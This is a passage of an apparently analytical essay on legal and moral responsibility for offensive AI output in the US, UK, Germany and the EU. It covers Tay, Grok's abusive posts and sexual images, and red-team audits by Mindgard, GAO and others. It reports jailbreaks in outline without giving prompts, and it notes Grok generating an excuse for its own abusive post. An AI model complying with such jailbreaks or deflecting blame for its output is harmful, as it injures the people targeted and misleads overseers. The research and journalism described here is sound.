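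The Section 230 defense is much weaker for the fourth prompt or a jailbreak. An information content provider is anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating or developing the information, so there can be more than one. A user who names the survivor, chooses the crime and rewords the request until the model complies is at least partly responsible for the accusation. If so, it is her own information and Section 230 doesn't protect her. The court in *Barrett* similarly warned that a user who is actively involved in creating a post would at some point become an original source, though it didn't have to decide when.

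Section 230 doesn't require Ana to have written the words herself, so it isn't enough to argue that the model generated them and she supplied only a topic. The better test is whether she supplied what makes the statement defamatory. She did if her prompt contained the accusation. If she asked for a joke about the town and the model added an accusation, she has a real argument that she didn't.

Ben and Carla are usually protected if they pass the accusation on unchanged, because it came from somebody else, whether that was Ana, the company or both. However, *Barrett* and *Banaian* both concerned text written by people, so neither settles how courts should treat a chat model.

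Section 230 doesn't apply to federal crimes, so it doesn't protect someone who reposts a criminal threat or a sexual image covered by federal law. It also applies only online and wouldn't protect Ben if he printed the accusation on a leaflet.

### Sending and reposting in Britain

English law has no equivalent of Section 230 for ordinary users. It generally treats people who repeat a libel as if they had made the accusation themselves, although the target must show that the publication caused or is likely to cause serious harm to their reputation.

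After the BBC wrongly linked an unnamed politician to child abuse, Sally Bercow tweeted to ask why Lord McAlpine was trending, followed by the words "innocent face". In 2013 the High Court held that her tweet repeated the accusation and was libellous. A laughing face from Ben could have a similar effect if it suggests that he knows the accusation is true. McAlpine also pursued other Twitter users, but he asked those with fewer than 500 followers only for a donation to charity.

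Britain also criminalises some messages that contain no false claim. Section 127 of the Communications Act 2003 makes it an offence to send a grossly offensive message over a public electronic network, punishable by up to six months in prison. In *DPP v Collins* (2006), the House of Lords, then the highest court, held that the offence is complete when the person sends the message, even if nobody receives it or takes offence. The sender must at least have known that the message could grossly offend the people it was about.

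An offence that depends on sending can cover private messages, and one conviction is very close to Ana's case. Seventy-two people died in the 2017 fire at Grenfell Tower in London. The following year, Paul Bussetti filmed people laughing as they burned a cardboard model of the tower, with paper figures at the windows, and sent the video to WhatsApp groups. Someone else posted it online, where it caused outrage. A court acquitted Bussetti, but the High Court overturned the acquittal, and in 2022 he pleaded guilty and received a ten-week suspended sentence. The video wasn't AI-generated, but that doesn't matter under section 127.

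If Ana lives in Britain, she may commit an offence by sending the joke to Ben, even before he shows it to anyone. A strict reading of the law might also cover her prompt, since it too travels over a public network. But prosecuting her for the prompt would be hard to reconcile with the right to free expression, which British courts consider in these cases.

Ben and Carla face the same offence. In August 2024, during riots that followed the murder of three girls in Southport, Lee Dunn shared three pictures on Facebook portraying Asian men as a threat to British towns. He pleaded guilty under section 127 and was jailed for eight weeks. One picture showed men with knives outside Parliament and a crying white child in a Union Jack T-shirt, which matches the description of an AI-generated image then circulating on X. Dunn was sentenced for sharing the pictures, and the offence did not require the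 prosecution to show who or what had made them.

Stirring up racial hatred is a more serious offence, with a maximum sentence of seven years in prison. Lucy Connolly received 31 months in 2024 for a post on X that called for people to set fire to hotels housing asylum seekers. This law could also apply to someone who elicits racist propaganda but doesn't publish it, because possessing such material with a view to publishing it is an offence. But the residents of a stricken town aren't a racial group, so the law wouldn't cover Ana's joke.

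### Germany and the European Union

German law makes insult a crime, punishable by up to one year in prison, or two if the insult is public. Unlike defamation in the United States, insult covers contempt as well as false claims. Disparaging the memory of the dead is also a crime, which carries up to two years and normally requires a complaint from a relative. The second offence fits Ben's post better than almost anything in American or English law, though prosecutors would have to show that the joke was about identifiable people and seriously degraded them.

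Ana is fairly safe in Germany if she keeps the joke to herself. Even a private message to a close friend may not count as an insult, because German courts allow people some freedom to be rude about others in confidence.

A false accusation brings more risk. German law punishes anyone who asserts or spreads a damaging claim about another person that can't be proved true, so Ben and Carla can't defend themselves by saying that the claim started with Ana. If they know it is false, the maximum sentence is higher.

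Germany's main offence of incitement to hatred protects national, racial, religious and ethnic groups, among others. Its most serious form carries three months to five years in prison. Producing hateful material in order to spread it, or to help someone else spread it, is also an offence and carries up to three years. A user who gets a chat model to write racist propaganda for a website could therefore be guilty before posting it. This part of the law wouldn't apply to a user who only wanted to find out whether the model would comply.

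A 2008 EU framework decision requires member countries, at a minimum, to punish public incitement to violence or hatred against people because of their race, colour, religion, descent, or national or ethnic origin. This includes incitement by spreading pictures. The decision concerns public conduct, so it does not require countries to punish a prompt that stays private.

### Where making the image is the offence

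In England and Wales, making a fake sexual image of an adult can now be a crime even if the maker shows it to nobody. The *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* made it an offence to intentionally create a "purported intimate image" of somebody who doesn't consent, unless the maker reasonably believed that they did. Requesting such an image is a separate offence. Both currently carry up to six months in prison, a fine or both, and proving a reasonable excuse is a defence to either.

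Parliament passed the law in June 2025, but the offences didn't take effect until February 6, 2026, under the Ministry of Justice's *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 (Commencement No. 5) Regulations 2026*. According to Wiggin's *Non-consensual Intimate Images* (2026), the government decided to act because of the controversy over people using Grok to produce sexualised pictures.

The request offence applies even if no image results, and even if the person who receives the request is abroad. But the Act defines a request as one directed to a person or made available to people, and a chat model isn't a person. Someone who publicly asks Grok to undress a woman has probably made a request under this definition, because other people can see the post. A private prompt is less clearly covered, whether or not the model refuses it, though prosecutors could argue that it is a request to the company, which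 counts as a person in law.

If that argument fails, a private prompt that the model refuses may not be an offence. English law punishes attempts only at crimes serious enough for the Crown Court, and this one isn't. If the model complies, the user has probably created the image, so the prosecution doesn't need the request offence.

The Act covers only images that look like photographs or films. It does not cover an obvious cartoon or a sexual story about a named survivor, however detailed the story is.

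Sharing intimate deepfakes was already a crime, because earlier legislation on sharing intimate images expressly includes them (Kingsley Napley, 2026). That legislation also covers threats to share such images (JMW, *Non-consensual intimate images*). Sending the image to one friend counts as sharing, so Ana, Ben and Carla could each commit the offence in turn.

Suppliers may be liable too. Since June 29, 2026, the UK's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* has made it an offence, punishable by up to three years in prison, to make or supply a "thing" for use in generating these images. A "thing" includes information in electronic form, so a person who posts a jailbreak prompt designed to produce fake nudes might be guilty. Someone who posts a general-purpose prompt could argue that a reasonable person wouldn't think it was meant for that.

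### The American law on publishing the image

The U.S. *TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025) covers the same kind of image but targets publication. The act makes it a federal crime to use an online service to "knowingly publish" a realistic sexual fake of an identifiable adult without their consent, if the publisher intends harm or causes it. This excludes images that concern a matter of public interest and images of something the person voluntarily exposed in a public or commercial setting. The maximum sentence is two years in prison, or three if the person depicted is a child. Threatening to publish a fake can also be a crime, but the act doesn't cover making one.

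*A Takedown of the Take It Down Act* (2025), published on Eric Goldman's blog, explains that these criminal provisions took effect when the Act became law on May 19, 2025. Consenting to an image's creation doesn't count as consenting to its publication, so someone who lets a partner make a fake for private use is still protected if the partner posts it.

The Act is less clear about people who pass an image on. The Congressional Research Service's *The TAKE IT DOWN Act* notes that the Act defines neither "knowingly" nor "publish". Reposting an image to 30,000 followers looks like publishing by any ordinary standard. Sending it to one friend is more doubtful, because "publish" may not be as broad here as it is in defamation law. Someone who passes an image on could also argue that they believed it was real or believed the woman had agreed to it, and courts will have to decide how much that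 person needed to know.

The first conviction involved much more than one post. James Strahler, of Columbus, Ohio, had more than 24 AI platforms on his phone, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of Ohio (*Columbus man pleads guilty to cyberstalking exes, creating AI-generated obscene material*). He harassed his victims with real and AI-generated sexual images and threats of violence. 404 Media's *First 'Take It Down Act' Sentencing Puts Man Behind Bars* reports that he was sentenced to 15 years in September 2026 and that investigators had found more than 3,000 abuse images on his devices. Much of that sentence must reflect his other crimes, including those involving images of children, so it is a poor guide to the likely sentence for posting a single fake of an adult.

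American law may move closer to the British approach if Congress passes the DEFIANCE Act. The bill would let people sue anyone who knowingly makes a sexual fake of them intending to disclose it, knowingly discloses one, or solicits and receives one. It passed the Senate in January 2026, but CBS News' *Paris Hilton returns to Capitol to push for House vote* reported in November that it had stalled in the House. The bill would still not apply to someone who makes a fake without intending to show it to anyone.

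The EU takes a position in between. A 2024 directive on violence against women requires member countries to punish people who produce a sexual fake and then make it available to the public, if this is likely to cause serious harm. Countries have until June 2027 to comply and may adopt stricter rules. The wording does not clearly cover someone like Carla, who might spread a fake she had no part in making.

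### Liability by act and place

In this table, the elicitor hasn't shown the output to anyone, and the re-sharer passes it on unchanged. The sexual images are realistic fakes of adults who haven't consented. Laws on sexual images of children are much stricter, and some US states go further than federal law.

| Act | Place | Elicitor | Publisher | Re-sharer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruel joke about disaster victims | United States | Lawful | Almost always lawful | Almost always lawful |
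| | England and Wales | Normally lawful | Possible crime if grossly offensive, even in a private message | Same as publisher |
| | Germany | Lawful | Possible crime of insult or of disparaging the dead | Possible crime, depending on context |
| False accusation against a named person | United States | Not liable | Can be sued, unless Section 230 applies | Section 230 usually protects online reposts |
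| | England and Wales | Not liable | Can be sued if it causes serious harm | Can be sued if the repost causes serious harm |
| | Germany | Not liable | Crime, unless proved true | Crime, unless proved true |
| Incitement to racial hatred | United States | Lawful | Lawful unless it incites imminent lawless action | Same as publisher |
| | England and Wales | Crime if kept with a view to publishing it | Crime | Crime |
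| | Germany | Crime if made in order to spread it | Crime | Crime |
| Sexual fake | United States (federal) | Not covered by the TAKE IT DOWN Act | Crime if it meets the Act's conditions | Probably the same, but "publish" is undefined |
| | England and Wales | Crime | Crime | Crime |
| | EU directive, due by June 2027 | Not covered | Crime for someone who also made it, if serious harm is likely | Unclear for someone who didn't make it |

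## What share falls on the company that runs the model

A company that runs a chat model is responsible for its own conduct, including how easy it made offensive output to obtain and whether it also published that output. The company can usually point out that a user asked for the output, which is a good reason to hold the user responsible as well.

### Tay

On March 23, 2016, Microsoft released Tay, a Twitter chatbot that imitated a young American and learned from its conversations. Within hours users had got it to post racist and antisemitic abuse, partly by telling it to repeat what they typed, and Microsoft took it offline in less than a day. Peter Lee, a senior Microsoft researcher, apologised two days after the release, writing that some users had mounted a coordinated attack on a weakness in Tay and that Microsoft took full responsibility for not having foreseen it.

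Lee was right on both points. The users behaved badly, and many of the words were theirs. But Microsoft had given anyone on Twitter a way to put those words on an account bearing its name, with nobody checking them first.

In their 2016 article *Talking to Bots*, Gina Neff and Peter Nagy studied what Twitter users wrote about Tay. Some users saw the bot as a victim of the people who had corrupted it, while others saw it as a sign of how dangerous AI could become. Neither view places much responsibility on Microsoft, which had decided to let strangers teach the bot in public. Neff and Nagy argue that Tay's behaviour came from the bot and its users together. That seems right about how the abuse arose, but it doesn't settle who should have prevented it.

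Microsoft's main excuse for what its chatbot Tay posted was that it hadn't thought of the particular attack users made. Companies that later connected a chat model to a public account could no longer use that excuse.

### The "vulgar" posts on X

Ten years later, Grok had its own account on the social network X and replied publicly when users mentioned it in a post. In early March 2026, asking Grok for "vulgar" remarks became popular.

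TechRadar's *Elon Musk’s Grok sparks outrage with vulgar posts about religion* describes two of Grok's replies. One blamed Liverpool supporters for the 1989 Hillsborough disaster, in which 97 people died, although an inquest had concluded in 2016 that the fans were not responsible. The other, to a request for a vulgar attack on Manchester United, was about the 1958 Munich air disaster, which killed 23 people, including several of the club's players. Inside World Football's *Grok’s offensive Man Utd and Liverpool posts condemned* reports other posts about the Heysel Stadium disaster and the death of the Liverpool forward Diogo Jota. Sky News journalists also found racist abuse about Islam and Hinduism.

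Both clubs complained to X, and the British government called the posts "sickening and irresponsible". X removed some of them, but others were still visible on March 9. Sky News' *Elon Musk's X grilled over 'appalling and offensive' Grok posts on Hillsborough* (2026) reports that Emily Thornberry, who chairs the House of Commons foreign affairs committee, raised the matter at a hearing. Wifredo Fernández, X's head of global government affairs, admitted there had been "some unacceptable responses" and said engineers were working to prevent more.

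When users complained about the Hillsborough post, Grok generated the defence that football fans are not a protected group, so the post wasn't hate speech under British law. Its output also described the post as a "prompted, exaggerated response" to a request for football banter, according to LBC.

The legal part of this reply is only partly right. Britain's laws against stirring up hatred cover race and religion but don't protect football supporters. The offence of sending a grossly offensive message doesn't depend on a protected group, and prosecutors have pursued fans for chants that mock the Hillsborough dead. That offence also covers anyone who causes such a message to be sent, so a user who publicly asked Grok for the post might be guilty of it. It would be harder to convict anyone at X, because the prosecution would have to show that a particular person knew enough about the message.

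The claim that the post was "prompted" came from the model, so it is not the company's stated position. It is still the obvious defence, and users did ask for abuse. A user who told Grok to mention Hillsborough is about as responsible as Ana. A user who asked only for something vulgar about a football club is less responsible, because the model added the mention of the dead.

X, however, bears far more responsibility than the company whose model Ana used. Ana had to get past a refusal, but the users who asked Grok for "vulgar" posts did not, so their requests were not jailbreaks. Ana's joke also stayed private until Ben decided to post it, whereas Grok's abusive replies went straight onto its public account. X had therefore taken on Ben's role as well as its own. Ben at least read the joke before he posted it, but X had set up its service so that nobody would read the replies before they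 were published.

xAI, the firm that then owned both Grok and X, had also sold Grok on its lack of propriety, and Elon Musk often boasted about it. There is nothing wrong with selling a rude chatbot to people who want one. But the Hillsborough families hadn't agreed to any of it.

### Three million images

X itself had already argued that users were responsible. Around the new year, users had begun asking Grok to alter photographs of real people to show them undressed or in sexual poses. DW's *Can the EU take on Musk over AI 'undressing' feature?* (2026) put the total at about three million sexualised images in less than two weeks, including some of children.

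After nearly a week of criticism, X's safety team warned that people who prompted Grok for illegal content would face the same consequences as people who uploaded it, according to Ars Technica's *X blames users for Grok-generated CSAM; no fixes announced* (2026). X promised to remove such material, ban the accounts responsible and work with the police. Gulf News' *Musk says users, not Grok, are liable — but regulators aren’t convinced* reports that Musk said much the same.

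X was right to threaten these users, who were degrading real people and in some cases committing crimes. But the comparison with uploading is misleading, because a website only stores and displays an uploaded image, whereas the company's own model made these images. Bloomberg's *Grok Sexual Images Draw Rebuke, France Flags Content as Illegal* (2026) noted that Grok's output had apparently violated its maker's policy, which forbids sexualising children.

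Banning users is also a slow remedy at that scale, because by the time a user is banned, the image already exists, and on X other people may have seen it.

xAI showed that it could do more than ban people when it restricted image editing on January 14. Reuters' *Musk dealt blow over Grok deepfakes, but regulatory fight far from over* (2026) adds that Musk had at first laughed off the trend. Lawfare reported that some users could still make such images after the restrictions, but the restrictions still undermine the idea that only users could have prevented the problem. By the time of the "vulgar" posts two months later, the company had also seen, very publicly, what people would ask Grok to do.

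### What regulators and courts have done

Britain's media regulator, Ofcom, opened an investigation into X on January 12. Ofcom can fine a company up to £18 million or 10 per cent of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater, and in the worst cases it can ask a court to block a site.

The investigation concerns X as a place where people share images because Britain's Online Safety Act mainly covers material that users share with one another or find through a search, as Ofcom (2026) explained in February. The Act generally doesn't cover an image that a chatbot makes for one person unless the image is pornographic, and then it requires only age checks. Ofcom therefore said that it could not investigate the creation of illegal images by Grok's separate app. The Act regulates the company much more closely when people use its service to publish material than when they only use it to generate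 material.

Ofcom tested X and Grok with its own accounts in February and March. In May, Ofcom accepted commitments from X on handling illegal hate and terrorist content, according to the policy tracker Digital Policy Alert. On October 14 it narrowed the Grok investigation to illegal content, partly because X had fixed an unrelated weakness in its age checks. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company and its compliance with duties* (2026) still listed the case as open then, with no provisional finding against the company.

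The European Commission opened its own investigation on January 26. EU law requires very large platforms to assess and reduce the risks of their services. The Commission is investigating whether X did this for Grok, and whether X sent it a risk report before adding Grok's features (European Commission, *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act*, 2026).

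There is some evidence that the company behind Grok did not take enough care. In *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, Vergnolle (2026) found that none of X's three annual risk reports mentioned Grok, and that one rated the spread of child abuse images as a low risk. Vergnolle also cites a report, based on internal documents, that Grok's safety team had only two or three people for most of 2025. By one estimate, Grok had 83.5 million monthly users at the end of that year. If these figures are right, it is hard to argue that users simply outwitted a careful company. The European Commission had still not reached a decision when Vergnolle wrote on December 3.

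French prosecutors sought charges against Musk and X in May, including one for denying crimes against humanity, Newsday reported. Lawsuits in the United States accuse xAI of leaving out standard safeguards. None of these cases has yet produced a ruling on how to divide responsibility between the company and its users.

Since December 2, 2026, the EU has banned AI systems that make sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act*, a provider may not put a system on the market without adequate technical safeguards against making such images. A provider therefore can't escape the ban just by showing that a user typed the request, although it can argue that its safeguards were adequate. The ban also covers anyone who uses a system to make such images. It doesn't apply to cruel jokes, however offensive.

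### Who performed the act?

A company might argue that it did nothing, because its software responded automatically and only the user made a choice. American courts have accepted a version of this argument in copyright cases, holding that when software automatically carries out a user's request, the user is the one who performs the act.

Henderson and colleagues doubt that a company whose model generates harmful text will be protected just because no employee decided how to answer the prompt. They expect courts to treat designing and releasing a model that responds to prompts as a deliberate act by the company.

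GEMA, which collects royalties for songwriters, sued OpenAI for copyright infringement because ChatGPT reproduced the lyrics of nine well-known German songs. OpenAI argued that users were responsible for the output because their prompts had produced it. On November 11, 2025, the Munich Regional Court rejected that argument and held OpenAI responsible. The court reasoned that the prompts were simple and that OpenAI had chosen the training data, designed the models and run them, so its models had largely determined the output.

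The reasoning fits the "vulgar" posts well, since those prompts were simple too. It fits a jailbreak less well, because the more a user's prompt shapes the output, the less the model determines. The ruling also concerned lyrics that the models had memorised from their training data, whereas a new joke depends more on the user's request. It came from a trial court and is about copyright, so it does not establish that OpenAI would be liable for an insult. The same court dismissed GEMA's claim that altered lyrics had violated the songwriters' personality rights.

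American companies have one more possible defence, since Section 230 protects online services from liability for what other people write. Safety tuning may weaken this defence because, as Henderson and colleagues point out, a model's output looks more like the company's own speech when the company pays people to write and refine its replies. A company that relied on ratings from its users instead would have a better claim to protection, but users could corrupt its model more easily, as they did with Tay. The law could then reward the less careful company, which is a good reason for courts not to make immunity depend on this difference.

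### Superseding cause

A careless company may still escape liability by blaming a superseding cause, which is a later act by someone else that courts treat as the real cause of the harm. Suppose a garage fails to repair a car's brakes, and the driver then deliberately runs somebody over at full speed. The garage was careless, but the driver's choice is the superseding cause.

Henderson and colleagues give the example of someone who gets past a model's safeguards, possibly by giving it a script of abusive dialogue to improvise from. That person then connects the model to social media and uses it to bully large numbers of vulnerable people. A court might treat the bully as the superseding cause of the harm. The more someone has changed the system, through elaborate prompts or further training, the more sense it makes to hold that person liable.

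The company may share responsibility for misuse it could have foreseen. If a hotel gives room keys to anyone who asks and a thief uses one to rob a guest, the hotel can't put all the blame on the thief, because the risk of theft is what made its behaviour careless. Henderson and colleagues similarly note that a victim could argue that the company should have taken more reasonable precautions against manipulation.

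What counts as reasonable depends partly on cost. The American judge Learned Hand gave a well-known test in 1947, in a case about a barge that had broken loose. A person is careless if they fail to take a precaution when

$$B < P \times L$$

Here $B$ is the burden of the precaution, $P$ is the probability of harm without it, and $L$ is the size of the loss. The burden includes engineers' time and the innocent requests that a stricter model would refuse.

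If Ana spends a week inventing a new jailbreak, $P$ is small, because few people would do that, and $B$ is large, because the company would have to guard against many other possible jailbreaks too. Her conduct is also a good candidate for a superseding cause. If she copies a famous prompt from a forum, $P$ is much larger and the company can easily test for that prompt. When Grok answered plain requests for vulgar posts, $P$ was close to 1, and the company could have reduced the harm without removing vulgar humour, for example by stopping the public account from joking about mass deaths while still letting it insult a team's defending.

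The test is less precise than it looks, because nobody can reliably put a monetary value on a bereaved family's distress. More importantly, carelessness creates liability only if the law recognises the injury. An American family that can't sue Ben for a cruel joke will rarely be able to sue the company for helping to produce it. A large group such as Liverpool supporters can't normally sue for libel, even over a false accusation. In these cases the test is more useful for judging moral blame than for predicting a verdict.

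The company's responsibility also depends on what it knows. In *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), the US Supreme Court held that social media companies had not aided a terrorist attack merely because the group behind it used their ordinary services. Henderson and colleagues infer that general knowledge of misuse will rarely make an AI company liable for helping someone commit a crime. However, they think a company could be liable for defamation if it knows that its model keeps repeating a particular falsehood and does nothing. A victim's complaint can give the company that knowledge, so the company should act on it quickly even if it could not have prevented the first post.

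### How much a company can prevent

The argument from foreseeability is strongest if companies can prevent most misuse. Steel, Owen and Bridgman (2026), in *Online Harms AI Audit*, tested this in Canada in May and June 2026 by trying to get harmful content from four popular chatbots over long conversations. The attacks covered seven kinds of harm that the country's online safety law addresses. About one attack in three succeeded, and attackers could get help with six of the seven harms.

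The products differed very widely around the average. When the researchers made the same request to all four, Claude turned down every wording of it, while Gemini went along and produced harmful material. A filter on Meta's chatbot stopped the exchange at the outset, and ChatGPT's results fell somewhere in the middle. One attack worked about two times in three on one product and about one time in 60 on another, a fortyfold gap.

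This is good evidence against a company's claim that its users are entirely to blame. The same people made the requests, so the difference came from the products. Steel and colleagues conclude that each company chooses how much protection to provide. FAR.AI found hundreds of working jailbreaks for some companies' models and none for others, which supports the same conclusion.

The audit is weaker evidence about offensive jokes, because the researchers tested harms serious enough to be named in law. A count of successful attacks also doesn't show how many innocent requests a product refuses. Meta's approach of blocking whole conversations could refuse many of them.

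Protection was also unstable. A single update to Gemini left its overall failure rate about the same, but made it safer against some harms and less safe against others. The versions that companies offer to app developers had few safeguards, and apps built on them inherit that weakness. If a small firm builds a joke-writing app on such a version and releases it without adding safeguards, it shares responsibility with the larger firm that supplied a model with little protection.

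On June 10, 2026, the Canadian government introduced Bill C-34, the Safe Social Media Act, the country's first bill to place safety duties directly on AI chatbots. It would regulate the finished product, since companies train the models outside Canada. Steel and colleagues think this is probably the right choice, though not enough on its own. It would at least let a regulator judge the protection users receive, whether it comes from a model's training, as with Claude, or from a separate filter, as with Meta.

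### The reply that no filter is perfect

Companies can reply that every safeguard fails sometimes, and that stricter ones block legitimate speech. Both claims are true.

The Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression (FIRE), an American free-speech group, argues in *Did Grok break the law?* that existing law already applies to users who make or share illegal images and, in limited cases, to developers who knowingly help them. It warns that broad new government rules would discourage lawful expression, including much that is merely distasteful. FIRE would rather rely on public pressure and the threat of lawsuits to make xAI improve its safeguards.

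This objection is a serious one against a law that punished companies for every offensive reply. Such a law would push them to refuse requests from novelists and historians, and it would let officials decide which jokes are acceptable. The objection is a much weaker defence of what happened on X. FIRE expects xAI to redesign its systems, which makes sense only if the company could have done better. Public pressure led to restrictions in January, but only after Grok had made an enormous number of images.

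The reply also leaves out the difference between writing something and publishing it. A company can let a model write crude material for a user who asks in private while applying stricter rules to an account that posts automatically. The user can still post the material under their own name. Stricter rules for the public account would therefore block very little legitimate speech, and a person who has read the words would decide whether to publish them.

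No company should have to guarantee that its model never writes anything vile. If Ana gets past a well-tested refusal with a new trick, and the company fixes the weakness when it learns of it, the company bears little responsibility. Its share is larger if it had ignored a known weakness, and largest if its model complied with a plain request and published the result.

### How jurors divide the fault

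When a case reaches court, jurors may not divide fault along these lines. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, asked 199 people in the United States to act as jurors. Each judged two of four accidents involving generative AI: a faked kidnapping, a harmful weight-loss plan, a leaked manuscript and the deletion of a business's data.

In the first phase, the jurors divided 100 per cent of the fault among the victim, the company that deployed the AI, the user and the AI system. The researchers then explained that an AI system isn't a legal person and can't bear fault, and asked the jurors to divide the fault again among the other three. In the last phase, the jurors learned how their percentages would affect what the victim received and could revise them once more.

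Among the 190 people whose answers passed the attention checks in both cases, 69 (36 per cent) gave the AI system some of the fault at least once. The important question is where that fault went when they could no longer assign it to the AI. Three jurors began with identical answers about the leaked manuscript but then went different ways:

| | Victim | Company | User | AI system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
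| First answer of all three | 10% | 40% | 35% | 15% |
| First juror's second answer | 10% | 55% | 35% | – |
| Second juror's second answer | 12% | 47% | 41% | – |
| Third juror's second answer | 25% | 30% | 45% | – |

The first juror moved all of the AI's fault to the company. The second scaled up everyone's share in proportion. The third reduced the company's share and gave more to both the user and the victim. Nguyen and colleagues call it blame leakage when the AI's fault ends up with anyone other than the company. They measure it as

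$$L = a - \Delta_D$$

where $a$ is the fault first given to the AI and $\Delta_D$ is the change in the company's share. The leakage is 0 percentage points for the first juror, 8 for the second and 25 for the third.

By this measure, fault leaked in 71 of the 97 judgments that had blamed the AI. It went only to the user in 31, only to the victim in 23 and to both in 17. The measure assumes that the company should take over all the AI's fault, which is debatable, and Nguyen and colleagues don't commit to that assumption. When they counted leakage only if it went beyond raising everyone's share in proportion, as the second juror did, it appeared in 26 of 95 judgments, or 27 per cent.

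These percentages can greatly affect how much the victim receives. Suppose the loss is $100,000, the court deducts the victim's own share, and each defendant pays only for its own fault. The company would pay $55,000 under the first juror's division but only $30,000 under the third's. If the user had no money, the victim would receive nothing more.

The results may not fully apply to offensive output. All four cases were accidents, and none involved a user who deliberately sought abuse. Jurors might reasonably give such a user a much larger share. They might also assign less blame to a person insulted by a model than to someone who failed to check a suspicious phone call. The participants also answered alone online, without hearing lawyers or discussing the case with other jurors.

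Some American states use joint and several liability, under which a victim can collect everything they are owed from any one defendant at fault. Under the third juror's division, the victim could collect $75,000 from the company even if the user had nothing. Participants who knew about this rule seldom changed their percentages to avoid it in a way that affected who had to pay. Nguyen and colleagues therefore suggest a narrow version of the rule for those who deploy or use generative AI without reasonable care. If a survivor won a defamation case against both Ana and a careless company, he could collect the whole award from the company, which would then have to try to recover Ana's share from her.

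## Publishing offensive output for research and journalism

Ben posted Ana's joke to get a laugh by mocking people who had just died. A reporter might print the same joke to expose a fault in the model that wrote it. The bereaved families could be just as upset to read it in a newspaper, so a good motive alone doesn't justify printing it. The reporter also needs a point worth making, and should print no more of the joke than that point requires.

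### The Mindgard images

In early May 2026, researchers at Mindgard, a British company that tests AI systems for weaknesses, examined a prompt that had gone viral because ChatGPT answered it with eerie pictures. Mindgard's *ChatGPT Produces Snuff, Grok Produces Penthouse* reports that the researchers changed a word or two and got images of sexual abuse, torture and murder. The researchers therefore elicited these images themselves. One of them, Jim Nightingale, said the pictures left him in tears, according to Malwarebytes' *ChatGPT produced graphic violent images that shocked researchers* (2026).

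Mindgard reported the problem to OpenAI that month. According to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Rushes To Stop ChatGPT Creating Fake 'S\*\* Crime Scene' Images*, OpenAI sent an automated reply, introduced a first block that Mindgard got round, and took further measures after enquiries about the case. The BBC had reported the story by June 18, when The News International's *ChatGPT safety concerns grow over sexual, violent images created with simple prompts* (2026) quoted OpenAI as saying it had "introduced additional safeguards against this type of prompt".

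The BBC and Mindgard both published accounts, but they disclosed different amounts. The BBC said it had seen how OpenAI's GPT-5.4 model produced the images, which showed AI-generated adults, but it did not publish the exact prompt (B2B News, 2026). On June 22, Mindgard published its own account with redacted images and a description of its technique. Malwarebytes covered the story without linking to that post, partly because the images might distress readers even when redacted and partly because OpenAI had apparently not responded to Mindgard's report by then.

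The publicity seems to have changed something. Mindgard's private report got an automated reply, whereas OpenAI strengthened its safeguards after the press began asking questions. But Mindgard wrote in July that the problem persisted with only minor changes to the prompt. (Mindgard sells this kind of testing, so it benefits when companies' own fixes look inadequate.)

### What the GAO disclosed

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates on behalf of Congress, withheld more of the output. In spring 2026 it covertly tested whether ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok would help plan an attack. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, released on November 18, reports that all four did. Two produced plans for bombings and two for attacks on the electrical grid, each in under 12 hours. The prompts triggered safeguards on every platform, but GAO got around them with common techniques.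 Attack plans are dangerous as well as offensive, but GAO also had to decide how much of the output to show.

The report calls the products Platforms A to D, so readers can't tell which one produced which plan. It also omits the prompts and the "recipes" for the attacks, according to FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* (2026). It explains how GAO checked that the plans were feasible, and it includes statements from all four companies. But it describes the plans in some detail. Raw Story's *Chatbots tricked into plotting mass-casualty bombings as guardrails fail* (2026) mentions the kinds of target and an elaborate cover operation. A shorter description might have made the same point with less risk.

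GAO declined to say which product produced which plan because it didn't want to give attackers a roadmap. Naming the products would also have encouraged readers to rank them on very little evidence, since GAO ran only one test on each and the tasks differed. But without the names, the public can't hold any one company to account for its result.

The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, named the ten chatbots it tested with questions from simulated attackers. ASIS International reports that eight of them helped in more than half of their responses. Meta AI assisted 97 per cent of the time, while Claude discouraged the user 76 per cent of the time. Naming them is more useful here because the figures cover many responses. But the group also quoted some dangerous replies, which readers didn't need in order to compare the chatbots.

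### Conditions for justified publication

Publishing offensive output can hurt the people it degrades, upset readers and help other users produce more of it. Publication is justified if the public benefit outweighs these costs and the publisher has avoided any cost that the benefit doesn't depend on. In practice this means six conditions:

1. The output shows something that the public has good reason to know.
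2. The publisher shows no more of it than that point needs.
3. The publisher takes care to protect the people it targets.
4. The publisher explains the part that the prompt played.
5. The publisher withholds the method.
6. The publisher notifies the company before publication and gives it time to respond.

Mindgard and GAO both meet the first condition. ChatGPT is widely trusted, and a trivial change to a popular prompt made it produce images of sexual violence. Ana's joke would be a weaker story because it is already well known that a persistent user can get past a refusal. Grok's "vulgar" posts made a stronger story because the model complied with plain requests and the company's own account published the replies.

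The second condition usually rules out showing the whole output. Malwarebytes told its readers that ChatGPT had produced violent images of dead women, and that description is enough to understand the fault. Mindgard's July post used pictures to compare ChatGPT with Grok, describing ChatGPT's as closer to leaked crime scene photographs and Grok's as closer to a horror film. Pictures support that comparison better than words, but Mindgard could have shown them privately to researchers who wanted to check it.

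With text, the exact words matter more often. If a company says its model wrote satire and a reporter says it wrote abuse, readers may need to see the disputed sentence to decide. The reporter can print that sentence after a warning and leave out the rest of the output.

Protecting the targets is easier when the output shows no real people. However, Nightingale believed that the dead woman in one picture was based on one or more real victims. Nobody can confirm that from the picture alone, but the possibility is a good reason to obscure faces.

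Mindgard's *OpenAI ChatGPT Content Safety Explicit Image Bypass* (2026), from earlier in the year, is a harder case because it reports that ChatGPT could generate sexualised images of real people. Malwarebytes adds that some of the images showed public figures. Testers can usually demonstrate this kind of failure with images of people who have consented. When Reuters tested Grok, its reporters used photographs of themselves and one another. According to Malwarebytes, Grok produced sexualised images for 45 of 55 prompts, and for 29 of 43 in a second round five days later. Reuters got these results without degrading a stranger, and they are more informative about Grok than any single image would be.

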